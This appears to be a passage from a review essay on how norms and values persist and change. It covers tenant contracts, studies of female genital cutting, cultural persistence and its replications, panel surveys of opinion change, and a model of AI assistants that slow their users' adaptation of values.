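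In Tazewell County, in the north, the best farms were almost twice as productive as the worst, yet nearly all the contracts split the harvest equally. A tenant on the best land could therefore receive almost twice as much as a tenant on the same amount of the worst land. The data did not suggest that the best land attracted better farmers, which would have made its harvests larger than the soil alone would predict.

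Young's model has landlords weigh rent against custom. If a farm's expected harvest is worth s, the tenant's share is x, and n neighbouring farms use the same share, the landlord's inclination towards that contract is

(1 − x)s + γn

where γ is the strength of the pull towards local custom. The tenant's income, xs, must also be at least what other work would pay.

Suppose the harvest is worth $100,000, the tenant could earn $40,000 elsewhere, and all four neighbours split their harvests equally. If γ is $3,000, an equal split scores 62,000 and giving the tenant two fifths scores 60,000, so the landlord follows custom even though the tenant would accept less. If the harvest is worth $130,000, the tenant would accept one third. That contract scores about 87,000 against 77,000 for an equal split, so the landlord breaks with custom. The uniform contracts in Tazewell suggest that custom has a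 stronger effect than in this example, though Young and Burke did not have the data to estimate γ.

The model also predicts that each region's custom will reflect its average soil. Land in the south is generally poorer, so tenants there need a larger share to earn as much as they could elsewhere. The norm has therefore adapted to the region but not to the individual farm. A learner that treated the contracts as statements about fairness would wrongly infer that northern and southern farmers disagree about what tenants deserve. The learner also could not conclude that individually negotiated shares would be better, because on good land the landlord would gain what the tenant lost.

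### A test that went against the coordination model

Mackie argued that female genital cutting persists for the same reason as foot binding did. Cutting involves removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It has no known health benefits and can cause infection, infertility and fatal complications in childbirth. Many development agencies have based their programmes on Mackie's argument, but *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) was the first paper to test it on a large scale.

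In their version of the model, a marriage succeeds only if both families cut or neither does. A successful marriage is worth b to a family, and cutting costs c. If a share x of families cut, a family expects bx − c from cutting and b(1 − x) from not cutting. The two are equal when x is

(b + c) / 2b

If b is 10 and c is 2, this tipping point is 60 per cent. Above it, cutting spreads to everyone, and below it, cutting dies out. Communities should therefore have cutting rates near zero or near 100 per cent.

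The researchers looked for this gap in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They avoided relying on parents, who might misreport a practice that officials disapprove of. Families there almost always put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and at no other time in her early life. Traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In 2013 the study covered about 2,300 girls starting primary school. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked them whether and when they had been "purified", the local term for cutting.

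One community had an estimated rate of 100 per cent, and the others were spread between the extremes without a gap. Efferson and colleagues found that a statistical model that let each community have its own rate fitted far better than one with only two types of community.

Two norms could still coexist in one place if families married within separate groups. Young cites a study of 70 villages in rural Bangladesh that found a similar pattern with contraception. A Muslim or Hindu woman's use of contraception rose with its use in her own religious group, but not with its use in the other group in the same village. Efferson and colleagues tested whether hidden groups could explain the Sudanese results by measuring how readily 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive and negative words. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was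 only one, centred close to neutral. Communities with more favourable attitudes to cutting still tended to have higher rates of it.

Parents decide only once for each daughter, so some communities might have been moving slowly from one norm to the other, but that would not easily explain why attitudes varied so smoothly. Efferson and colleagues do not claim that marriage is irrelevant, and some families in every community said they would refuse a match over cutting. They conclude that families who cut were not all trapped by their neighbours' behaviour, because many lived next door to families who did not cut.

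*Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries* (La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) cites a study of 13 West African countries in which differences between households and individuals accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the persistence of female genital cutting. This makes parents' choices better evidence of their private values than the coordination model implies. However, the data do not include the girls' own wishes.

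### Families with different thresholds

People can care what their neighbours do without the community having a tipping point. In the working paper *Persistent Norms and Tipping Points*, Novak (2016) suggested that each household has its own threshold and will have its daughter cut if the local rate of female genital cutting is above it.

Suppose that in a community of 100 families, 20 will cut whatever others do and 30 never will. The thresholds of the other 50 are spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent. If a share x of families cut now, the share who will want to is

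0.2 + 0.5x

The rate settles at 40 per cent. If everybody stopped at once, 20 per cent would soon start again, and the rate would then rise to 30 per cent, then 35, and back towards 40. But if a campaign convinced 15 of the 20 committed families never to cut, others would follow, and the rate would settle at 10 per cent, with 30 fewer families cutting than before.

Novak tested the idea with new data from Burkina Faso rather than reanalysing the Sudanese data. Her early results suggested that many communities had a tipping point and had probably passed it. The published version, *Persistent norms and tipping points* (Novak, 2020), used data on more than 27,000 women born over four and a half decades and found tipping points in some communities and a stable intermediate rate in others. She estimated the thresholds by comparing families' choices with local rates, so shared influences such as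 a local health campaign could make neighbours seem more important than they were.

Female genital cutting has declined quickly in Burkina Faso. In the 2016 data, about 86 per cent of mothers with a daughter aged 11 or over had been cut, but only 38 per cent reported that their eldest daughter had been. Some mothers may have concealed a daughter's cutting because the country banned the practice in 1996, though Novak found little sign of this. A model trained on data from the mothers' generation would have greatly overestimated how many parents would choose cutting for their daughters.

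Private opinion may have changed even earlier. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe a model by Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr in which people want to fit in but do not know what others now think. People in the model give too much weight to past behaviour because everyone knows about it. As a result, behaviour changes more slowly than private values. Recent data on behaviour can therefore reflect values that people no longer hold.

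### What this means for campaigns

Agencies that rely on tipping often organise public declarations where families jointly promise to stop cutting. They hope the remaining families will then see that their daughters can marry without being cut. Efferson's co-author Sonja Vogt warned in a University of Zurich article that a declaration might attract only families who were already inclined to stop. The others may have private reasons for cutting, such as religious beliefs or ideas about femininity.

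Novak said in an interview with Koldas (2020), *Beyond the Tipping Point*, that declarations could help where a community has a tipping point, but that elsewhere campaigns need to change what families want. The Sudanese study does not show that declarations fail, because it did not test any interventions, as Efferson told Dewedar, a reporter for the news site SciDev.Net.

Campaigners could also encourage a milder form of cutting as a first step. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in Somalia in *A stepping stone approach to norm transitions* and found that the milder form might become the new norm. If most families want to avoid severe injury but still fear the social penalty for not cutting, they may adopt the milder form and then have less reason to stop altogether. A learner with data from partway through this change could mistake it for steady progress towards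 abandoning the practice.

### Ancestral climate and respect for tradition

Theories of cultural transmission predict that people should rely more on tradition where conditions change little between generations. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, used a version of Rogers' model to make this precise. If k is the cost of finding out what works, as a fraction of the benefit of being right, and d is the chance that conditions are redrawn at random in a generation, the share of people who copy the previous generation settles at

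(k − d) / (k(1 − d))

as long as d is below k. With k at one half, about 89 per cent of people follow tradition if d is 10 per cent, and about 57 per cent if d is 30 per cent. If d is 50 per cent or more, nobody does.

Giuliano and Nunn measured how much average temperatures varied across seventy 20-year generations between 500 and 1900, in the places where the ancestors of today's populations lived. They compared this with how strongly people in 74 countries identified with someone who thinks tradition is important. After adjusting for income, distance from the equator and other differences, they found that countries whose ancestral climate was more unstable by a typical amount scored 0.2 points lower on a six-point scale. Ancestral instability did not predict the other standard cultural traits they checked, so it is less likely to be a proxy for some general difference between countries.

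Behaviour followed a similar pattern. Cousin marriage, polygamy and women's participation in paid work persisted less in countries whose people had ancestors from unstable climates. In the United States, children of immigrants from such countries were less likely to marry within their ancestral group or to speak its language at home.

In a replication also called *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) compared the article's descriptions of its analyses of individuals with the computer code and reported 26 coding mistakes. For example, the analysis of Native Americans counted children under five as not speaking their traditional language, although the 1990 and 2000 censuses didn't ask about language for children that young. After Bertoli and colleagues corrected the mistakes they could, 9 of the 17 main estimates were no longer statistically significant.

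Giuliano and Nunn (2024) replied to an earlier version of the replication in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*. They argued that most of the choices it corrected were reasonable decisions about whom to include. One correction removed everyone without a recorded metropolitan area. They said this dropped rural America, where most Native Americans in the data lived. They reported that their conclusions held under the alternative choices, but conceded that some estimates weakened considerably when they included only urban Native Americans. Bertoli and colleagues kept their conclusion that the relationship was "more nuanced" when they published the replication in 2026. The dispute leaves the evidence on individuals weaker than it first appeared, but does not directly affect the comparison of 74 countries.

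If the original finding is right, people's respect for tradition has itself outlasted its causes. The climate data end in 1900, and few of the people surveyed depend on the weather as their ancestors did. They are following a rule about when to trust the past that suited their ancestors but may not suit them.

Giuliano and Nunn cite work by Voigtländer and Voth showing that anti-Semitic attitudes persisted in the same German towns for 600 years, though less in towns that were economically dynamic or open to trade. Values can also change quickly, sometimes for the worse. Puritans who settled Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century soon abandoned their traditional values and took up large-scale slavery and privateering.

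### The plough and a statistical objection

A plough takes more upper-body strength to use than a hoe. The economist Ester Boserup therefore suggested that men came to dominate field work in societies with ploughs, and that people there came to believe women belonged at home. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, found that descendants of societies that traditionally used the plough have less equal views about gender today, and that fewer women in these groups take part in paid work, politics and business.

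Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough. To address this, Alesina and colleagues compared places suited to crops that benefit greatly from ploughing, such as wheat, with places suited to crops that benefit less, such as sorghum. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* also reports that, among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country, those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal views about men and women.

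In 2019 the economist Morgan Kelly objected that neighbouring places in studies of this kind do not provide independent evidence, because they tend to resemble each other in climate, religion, wealth and much else. A historical map and a modern one can match simply because both change gradually from one region to the next. Kelly examined 27 prominent studies of persistence and replaced their main historical variable with random data generated to be similar in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the random data often explained modern outcomes better than the real history did.

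The objection could matter for Giuliano and Nunn's comparison of 74 countries, where the main estimate is about 2.6 times its standard error. If neighbouring countries are so similar that the 74 provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones, the estimate is no longer statistically significant by the usual test.

Comparing people who live in the same place answers part of this objection, because they share a climate, an economy and a set of laws. Studies of immigrants' children are therefore stronger evidence than comparisons between countries. But the countries their ancestors came from also resemble neighbouring countries. Italian and Greek families share more than a history of ploughing, and studying thousands of their children does not increase the number of ancestral countries. Kelly's later work also found that more elaborate methods of isolating cause and effect usually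 held up no better than simple comparisons.

Values clearly can last for centuries, but it is much less certain that the plough or the climate explains a particular difference between countries. A learner can record what people now believe about women's work without identifying the cause, but judging whether the belief still has a purpose requires identifying it. If Alesina and colleagues are right, an immigrant's child who works in an office may sincerely hold a view that arose from the physical demands of farming.

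### How fast selection between groups works

Norms can last for centuries without being better than the alternatives, as La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott also point out. Competition between groups could still remove bad norms, but only with enough time.

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used anthropologists' reports on New Guinea to estimate how quickly competition between groups can spread a useful practice. Depending on the region, between about 2 and 31 per cent of local groups disappeared in each generation. This was usually because their members scattered after a serious defeat and joined friends and relatives in other groups, not because everyone died. Soltis and colleagues calculated that at these rates a useful practice would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread from one group to most of the others.

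A simple calculation gives a similar result. Suppose that 10 per cent of groups without a certain norm disappear in each generation, that groups with the norm never disappear, and that copies of the surviving groups replace those lost. The norm then takes about 1,100 years to spread from 1 per cent of groups to half of them. If the norm only halves the risk of disappearing, it takes more than 2,000 years. Groups that imitate successful neighbours could change faster.

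Selection of this kind was far too slow to end foot binding in a generation or to reduce female genital cutting in Burkina Faso within a few decades. It also could not have tested the crop shares of Illinois, which are at most about two centuries old. In those cases people had their own reasons for changing their behaviour or keeping it.

Novak says that genital cutting has lasted more than 2,000 years in some places, which is long enough for selection to have acted on it. Yet Efferson and colleagues cite an estimate that the girls who turn 15 in a single year in six African countries will together lose nearly 130,000 years of life to complications that cutting causes in pregnancy and childbirth. A practice can do this much harm to women without destroying the group that follows it. Selection could act against cutting only where neighbouring groups did not practise it.

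## Survey evidence on how people's values change and what they hide

Historical records can show that a practice ended, but they rarely show whether the people who followed it changed their minds or died and left children who thought differently. Repeated surveys of the same people can distinguish the two. Models of opinion dynamics assume that adults revise their opinions throughout life, while many models of cultural transmission assume that people acquire a value when young and keep it.

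### Do adults keep changing their minds?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this disagreement into a test. In their active updating model, a person's answer to a survey question is their previous answer plus a change:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

In their settled dispositions model, the answer is a fixed personal baseline, U, plus a temporary deviation:

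y(t) = U + v(t)

Answers vary from survey to survey in both models, but only in the first do the changes last. Suppose someone supports a policy in 2006 and opposes it in 2008. If she has updated, the best guess for 2010 is that she will oppose it again. If her views are settled, the two earlier answers are equally good evidence of her baseline, and the best guess is halfway between them. Kiley and Vaisey therefore predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

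y3 = α + β[φy2 + (1 − φ)y1]

The weight on the more recent answer, φ, is 0.5 if views are settled and approaches 1 if people update and report their views accurately. β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third.

A learner with old and new data about the same person faces the same choice of weights. The learner should rely on the latest answer if φ is close to 1, and average the two answers if φ is 0.5, because the older one is then just as informative.

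Kiley and Vaisey used data from the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of American adults between 2006 and 2014, each group three times over four years. Of the 183 questions and scales they tested, 75 showed no evidence of updating. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18 people as the evidence of lasting change. But 129 is the expected number only if nobody really changed, so the number who did could be about twice 18, which is still under 2 per cent of the sample.

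Some kinds of question showed more lasting change than others.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Gender, family, race, civil liberties, confidence in institutions | No evidence of updating on more than half the questions in each group |
| Churchgoing, party identification, gun ownership | Changes more likely to last |
| Gay rights | Evidence of updating on all six questions |
| Government spending | Evidence of updating, but inconsistent answers |
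| Confidence in the executive branch | φ of 0.95 in the group for whom the president changed between the first and second interviews |

Changes in behaviour may last because other people help to maintain them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, whereas nothing similar supports a private change of ideology. The result for the executive branch is different, because the question referred to a new president, and people may have applied the same values to a different person.

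Updating varied with age on 22 of the 108 questions that showed any, and younger people updated more on most of these. Evidence of updating disappeared after age 30 for questions about political ideology and whether most people can be trusted.

The test tends to underestimate change. Mistakes in answering look like temporary changes and push φ towards 0.5. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the shift appears in α rather than φ. Four years is also a short time to observe change.

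In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used panel surveys lasting up to 36 years and fitted a model in which each person's views could change at their own constant rate. This model fitted best for 297 of 428 measures from five countries, while a model of settled dispositions fitted best for 112. But according to Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations per decade.

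Edelmann and colleagues argue that researchers had focused too much on whether people change and too little on how much. For 609 measures, they divided the lasting variation in answers into stable differences between people and changes within people during the study. Change within people accounted for 9.4 per cent of this variation for the median measure, and no more than 26 per cent for any measure. On more than 80 per cent of the questions they compared, it accounted for a smaller share among American college graduates than among other Americans.

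The other 90 per cent need not all come from childhood. A 60-year-old who joins a panel brings four decades of adult experience, and its effects all count as stable differences. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in two long German panels that values keep developing in adulthood, though more slowly than before. Kratz (2025), also using German data, found that people with more and less education differ more in their concern about immigration as they get older.

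On most issues, a model in which adults' opinions move substantially towards those of whoever they last spoke to is a poor description of American or European adults. When a person's answer changes, a learner should usually treat noise as the most likely explanation, unless the person is young or the issue is prominent.

### How a society can change while its members do not

Support for a policy can rise without anyone changing their mind, because adults die and young people with different views take their place. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born in the same period. For example, if 2 per cent of adults die and are replaced each year, and 30 per cent of those who die support the policy compared with 80 per cent of the newcomers, support rises by one percentage point a year, or 25 points over 25 years.

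Both processes usually operate together. Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, separates them with the identity

change in average opinion = C + W + R

C is the effect of changes in the mix of cohorts (cohort replacement), W is the effect of opinion changing within cohorts, and R is a usually small interaction between them. Keskintürk applied this to Americans' support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from 36.7 to 16.4 per cent between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Keskintürk's figures for each five-year step add up to a fall of about 11 points from replacement and about 9 from change within cohorts. Nearly all the change in the late 1970s came from replacement, but most of the change in the late 1980s came from within cohorts.

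Replacement can change public opinion only so fast, which helps to check claims about it. Kiley and Vaisey attributed rising support for legal marijuana mainly to replacement. But *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data to understand individual belief change* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2026) reports that support rose from about 35 to nearly 60 per cent in less than ten years. Even if a fifth of adults had been replaced in that time by people whose support was 70 points higher, support would have risen by only 14 points. Many people must therefore have changed their minds, perhaps in such a widely shared way that α absorbed the change.

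Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, studied which opinions change more because people change their minds and which change more because younger cohorts replace older ones. They took 56 questions that the World Values Survey had asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020, and had 802 people rate how hard their compatriots would find each one to discuss. Opinions on hard-to-discuss subjects, such as abortion and suicide, did not clearly change more or less than others, but cohort replacement tended to account for slightly more of the change that did occur. One possible reason is that people who avoid a subject don't learn what others think about it. If so, models in which opinions spread through conversation will work least well on these subjects, which involve some of the values people care about most.

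Researchers still disagree about how much ageing, events and generation each contribute to changes in attitudes. PsyPost's *The gender gap in politics is not widening as much* reports a recent analysis of American polls, which found that events affecting everybody explained much of the variation in attitudes and that generational differences mattered less. The question is hard to settle partly because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth, so no statistical method can separate the three effects without an extra assumption.

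The assumption that preferences are static is therefore more accurate for individuals than for populations. What an assistant learned about a 50-year-old user ten years ago is probably still roughly right. But a reward model trained on ratings collected from the general public ten years ago describes a population that has since lost some of its oldest members and gained a decade's worth of new adults. Even if none of the original raters had changed their minds, updating the model would mean deciding how much weight to give each generation.

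### Does change have a direction?

Opinion on many moral issues has moved in the same direction in different countries. Over half a century, opinion on 27 issues changed almost identically in the United States and Britain. For example, acceptance of homosexuality rose fast in both countries, while acceptance of premarital sex rose more slowly. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation based on the arguments people use.

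They divide moral arguments into "individualizing" ones, which appeal to harm, fairness or liberty, and "binding" ones, which appeal to loyalty, authority or purity. They assume that almost everyone responds to individualizing arguments, but that only moral conservatives also respond to binding ones. Supporters of gay marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, and opponents to purity and authority. If so, supporters can persuade both liberals and conservatives, while opponents mostly persuade conservatives.

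In their model, q is the share of liberals in the population. The shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with better individualizing arguments are l and c, and p is its share in the whole population. In each period a person hears an argument with probability d. If it is for the opposite opinion, it normally sways them with probability s. But arguments against the favoured opinion sway liberals less often, with probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage. The model's two equations can then be written as

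change in l = ds[(p − l) + al(1 − p)]

change in c = ds(p − c)

Conservatives move towards the average opinion, as they would if they copied people at random. Liberals do too, but with an extra push towards the favoured opinion. Combining the two groups gives

change in p = dsqal(1 − p)

This is never negative. If even a few liberals hold the favoured opinion at the start, everyone will eventually hold it. If half the population is liberal, a is 0.5 and ds is 0.2 per year, support for the opinion takes about 50 years to rise from 20 to 80 per cent. Midway through, support is about 14 percentage points higher among liberals than among conservatives.

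In an earlier test, the model's predictions fitted 44 years of American polling on moral issues. Strimling says in Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* that change is slower on euthanasia and pornography because both sides have powerful arguments. For the 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues used opinion data on 33 issues from 94 societies and asked people in Greece and the United States which arguments supported each side. The individualizing arguments predicted how norms had changed worldwide, and their effect was stronger in societies that rely more on such arguments.

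There is also some experimental evidence for the mechanism. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested short arguments on nine issues with 375 Americans. The Institute for Futures Studies reports in *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate* that arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while those about loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives. Strimling told Nautilus that the process also depends on people being able to argue freely.

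One weakness is that the people who matched arguments to positions did so after most of the change had happened, so they may have found it easier to think of fairness arguments for positions that had already become respectable. Strimling and colleagues point out that people in the United States, Britain, Brazil and Israel largely agree about which arguments support which positions. That makes local bias less likely, but people in all four countries may have heard the same winning arguments.

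The model also gives no reason to think the winning opinions are correct. Any type of argument that everyone accepted would have the same advantage over one that only some people accepted. Someone who thinks morality is about harm and fairness can welcome the result, while someone who values loyalty or reverence could see the same process as a steady loss. The blog post *Testing Moral Progress* argues that growing wealth explains changes in values better than gradual discovery of moral truth does.

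Other evidence on the direction of change is mixed. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Jetter (2025), in *On the post-Enlightenment evolution of moral universalism*, found that morally universal language became markedly rarer in books in five western European languages between 1800 and 2000, with a similar pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. Word counts measure what people published rather than what they believed, but they fit poorly with the idea that moral concern keeps widening.

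*Worldwide divergence of values* (Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a common end point. It analysed World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had moved further apart. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

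Opinion in two countries can diverge for a long time before converging. Suppose 10 per cent of people in each country hold an opinion, and the odds of holding it grow by about 5 per cent a year in one and 2 per cent in the other. After a century, the shares are about 94 and 45 per cent. After three centuries, both are above 97 per cent. Researchers with only forty years of surveys could not distinguish this pattern from permanent divergence.

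But different speeds cannot explain why some countries move in opposite directions. In early surveys, roughly a third of Pakistanis and slightly more Australians named obedience as an important quality to encourage in children. In recent surveys, about half of Pakistanis did, but fewer than a fifth of Australians. Such cases do not refute Strimling and colleagues' model, which allows for other causes of change in particular countries, but they make it risky for a learner to treat the current values of rich Western countries as a forecast of everyone else's. Even if other countries eventually adopted those values, the learner could misrepresent billions of people for generations.

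### What people think other people think

All these studies treat survey answers as evidence of private views. People have less reason to falsify their preferences in an anonymous survey than in front of neighbours, so comparing private answers with what people believe about others can show where public behaviour is misleading.

In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott compared men's private views with their guesses about other men's views in Saudi Arabia, where by custom husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. In an experiment with 500 young married men in Riyadh, about 87 per cent privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but on average the men guessed that only about 63 per cent of the others in their session agreed. The researchers paid for accurate guesses, and the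 sessions brought together men from the same area, many of whom knew one another.

The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure. All the men could choose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. A few months later, about 16 per cent of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent in the other group. More of them had also had interviews, but the difference in employment was too small to be statistically reliable.

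A system that inferred Saudi men's values from how few of their wives worked would have badly underestimated their support for allowing women to work. Yet most of the informed men still chose the gift card. A man can believe that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to take a job, and some wives may not have wanted one. Neither the survey answers nor the men's choices recorded what the women themselves preferred.

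Bursztyn and David Yang reviewed about 80 papers in *Misperceptions About Others* (2022) and found that misperceptions of others were widespread and that, on a given question, most usually erred in the same direction. People were more accurate about their own group than about other groups, and tended to think that others' views resembled their own. Giving people correct information generally made their beliefs more accurate.

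The pattern appears to be worldwide on climate change. For a 2024 paper, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. Respondents did not have to pay anything, so some may have overstated their generosity. If many did, the average guess could be closer than their own answers to the share who would actually give.

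The wording of a question to raters therefore matters. "Is this answer acceptable to you?" can produce a different result from "Would most people find this acceptable?", because the second question also measures raters' mistakes about one another's views. A system trained on answers to the second question could present those mistakes to its users as the majority view and so help maintain them. Publishing people's answers about their own views could help correct those mistakes, as it did in Riyadh.

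### How well models fit real opinions

A model of opinion change would be most useful to a learner if it could predict opinions that were not used to build it. Few models have been tested this way.

Juan Fernández-Gracia and colleagues tested in 2014 whether the voter model describes real voters. They added random changes of opinion to the model and used American commuting data to determine whom people could copy at home and at work. The model reproduced how much counties' votes differ in presidential elections and how the similarity between counties declines with distance. These results are good evidence about overall patterns, but the model doesn't predict which party will gain votes next.

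In 2022 Carlos Andrés Devia and Giulia Giordano sorted opinions in the World Values Survey into categories such as consensus, polarisation and clustering. They compared how opinions moved between these categories from one survey to another with the predictions of four models, including DeGroot's averaging and bounded confidence, and used the results to suggest improvements to the models. DeGroot's model has an obvious difficulty with such data because it predicts agreement, while countries remain divided on many questions for decades.

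Strimling and colleagues' model has a better record, partly because it predicts only which way opinion will move and on which issues it will move fastest, not who will change. The researchers have also published forecasts for 74 issues, which new polls can test without the risk that hindsight influenced how people matched arguments to positions.

However, the model's mechanism is hard to reconcile with the evidence on individuals. In the example with a 50-year transition, opinion moves by up to 1.4 points a year, but Kiley and Vaisey estimated that on most questions less than 1 per cent of adults made a lasting change in two years. Both could be right if moral arguments mainly influence people who are still growing up, or if the panel test misses shifts that most people share. In the first case, the model could predict national trends correctly but misrepresent how any adult would respond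 to an argument.

Keskintürk and colleagues explain why even good panel data may not settle such questions. They break the average change in opinion into three factors:

average change = rate × strength × direction

Rate is the share of people who change, strength is how far they move, and direction is the share of those people who move up minus the share who move down. An average rise of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean that everyone moved up by 0.1, or that 10 per cent of people went from complete opposition to complete support. It could also mean that 40 per cent moved up by 0.5 while 20 per cent moved down by 0.5.

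To find out which processes are plausible, they simulated many combinations of these factors, with different amounts of error in people's answers, and kept those whose results resembled the real data. The marijuana data fitted either a small shift among a large part of the population or a complete reversal by a small group. The method could rule out some explanations, but outside very narrow conditions, it could not reliably identify which individuals had changed.

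How a developer should treat old ratings depends on how people's views have changed. If everyone's views have shifted slightly, each old rating is slightly wrong and a general correction would fix them all. If a few people have reversed their views, most old ratings are still accurate, and the same correction would make them worse.

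## AI systems that learn from the people they influence

Unlike the learners in earlier sections, which only observe people, an AI assistant that learns its user's values can also change them by answering questions, drafting messages and giving advice. If it then learns from the changed values, the user and the assistant form a feedback loop. This loop delays people's adjustment to new circumstances in one model and can make their beliefs permanent in another.

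### An assistant that holds its user back

Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. They represent each person's values as a point in a space with many dimensions, but one is enough to show how the model works. Suppose it measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much weight someone gives to caring for elderly relatives. As the population ages, the weight that would serve people best rises. Call this best value E, the user's actual value V, and the assistant's estimate of the user's value M.

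At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the user's current value:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + L(V(t) − M(t))

L is the assistant's learning rate. M is therefore a moving average of the user's past values, in which recent values count most.

The user's value changes for four reasons. Experience pulls it towards E, neighbours pull it towards their own average, the assistant pulls it towards M, and it also fluctuates at random. Without the neighbours and the random changes, the rule is

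V(t + 1) = V(t) + w(E(t) − V(t)) + a(M(t) − V(t))

Here *w* is how fast the user adapts to circumstances, and *a* is how strongly the AI influences the user. Tomašev and colleagues call *a* "alignment strength" because they expect people to trust an assistant more, and so be more influenced by it, if it keeps closely to its model of their values.

Suppose that E rises by v at every step. After a while, V and M also rise by v at every step, each some distance behind. M rises by L times the gap between V and M, so this gap must be

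V − M = v / L

The assistant pulls the user back by a times this gap. Experience has to make up for that pull and also move the user forward by v:

w(E − V) = v + av / L

Dividing by w gives the user's lag behind the best value:

E − V = v(a + L) / (Lw)

The table uses the default settings from the paper's simulations, with v at 0.002, L at 0.1 and w at 0.05.

| AI influence (a) | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between user and assistant |
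|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Strong influence makes the user's lag five times as long, but the assistant matches its user's values just as closely as before. In the model, people stop using an assistant that misjudges their values. With a gap of only 0.02, though, they use it 99.8 per cent of the time in every row. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

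When a is 0.4, the assistant causes four fifths of the user's lag, but no comparison between the assistant and the user would reveal this. A developer who checked only how well the assistant predicted the user's choices would find nothing wrong. If the aim is to learn the values the user holds today, the user is an equally sound target in every row.

The lag is proportional to 1 + a/L, so it depends on the strength of the assistant's influence (a) relative to how quickly the assistant updates (L). If L were 0.8, an influence of 0.4 would make the lag only one and a half times as long as it would be with no influence. The lag grows if people also learn about the world through their assistants. When a is 0.1 and half of what users learn about their circumstances reflects the assistant's picture of those circumstances instead of the facts, the lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

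After a sudden change in circumstances, the assistant's estimate stays near the old values and pulls the user back towards them. Without AI influence, the user's distance from the new best value halves about every 14 steps. When a is 0.4, it halves only about every 75 steps once the user's first reaction is over. A population under strong influence was still badly adapted at the end of one 150-step simulation, and the paper describes it as trapped. But the paper also proves that the effects of a shock always die away in this model, so the population would still adapt after a long delay.

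### When circumstances wait for people

Circumstances depend partly on what people value. Employers, for example, may offer more leave to carers once more of their staff want it. In an extension of the model, E rises by v from outside causes, and the population's average value also pulls it back at a rate k. The speed at which everything changes is then

v / (1 + (k/w)(1 + a/L))

If k is 0.05, society changes at half of v, its speed without AI influence, and at a sixth of v when a is 0.4. The assistants make their users change more slowly, which slows change in the institutions, which then give users less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

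The user's lag is then only about 0.03, compared with 0.20 when circumstances change regardless of what people want. The lag is small because the society has slowed down along with its people, so a researcher who measured how well people fitted their society would conclude that strong AI influence did little harm.

### Is falling behind always a loss?

The model counts any distance from E as a loss. This assumes that a best set of values exists and that it moves in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not distinguish useful change from harmful change, and that attachment to past values could protect people when support for human rights is eroding. Something that held the Puritans of Providence Island to their old values might have kept them from taking up slavery. If no best values exist, the equations still show how much assistants slow change, but not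 whether the delay is bad.

The size of the lag also depends on circumstances changing steadily in one direction. If E instead wanders at random in steps of the same size, the user's typical error is only about 0.006 without AI influence and 0.014 when a is 0.4.

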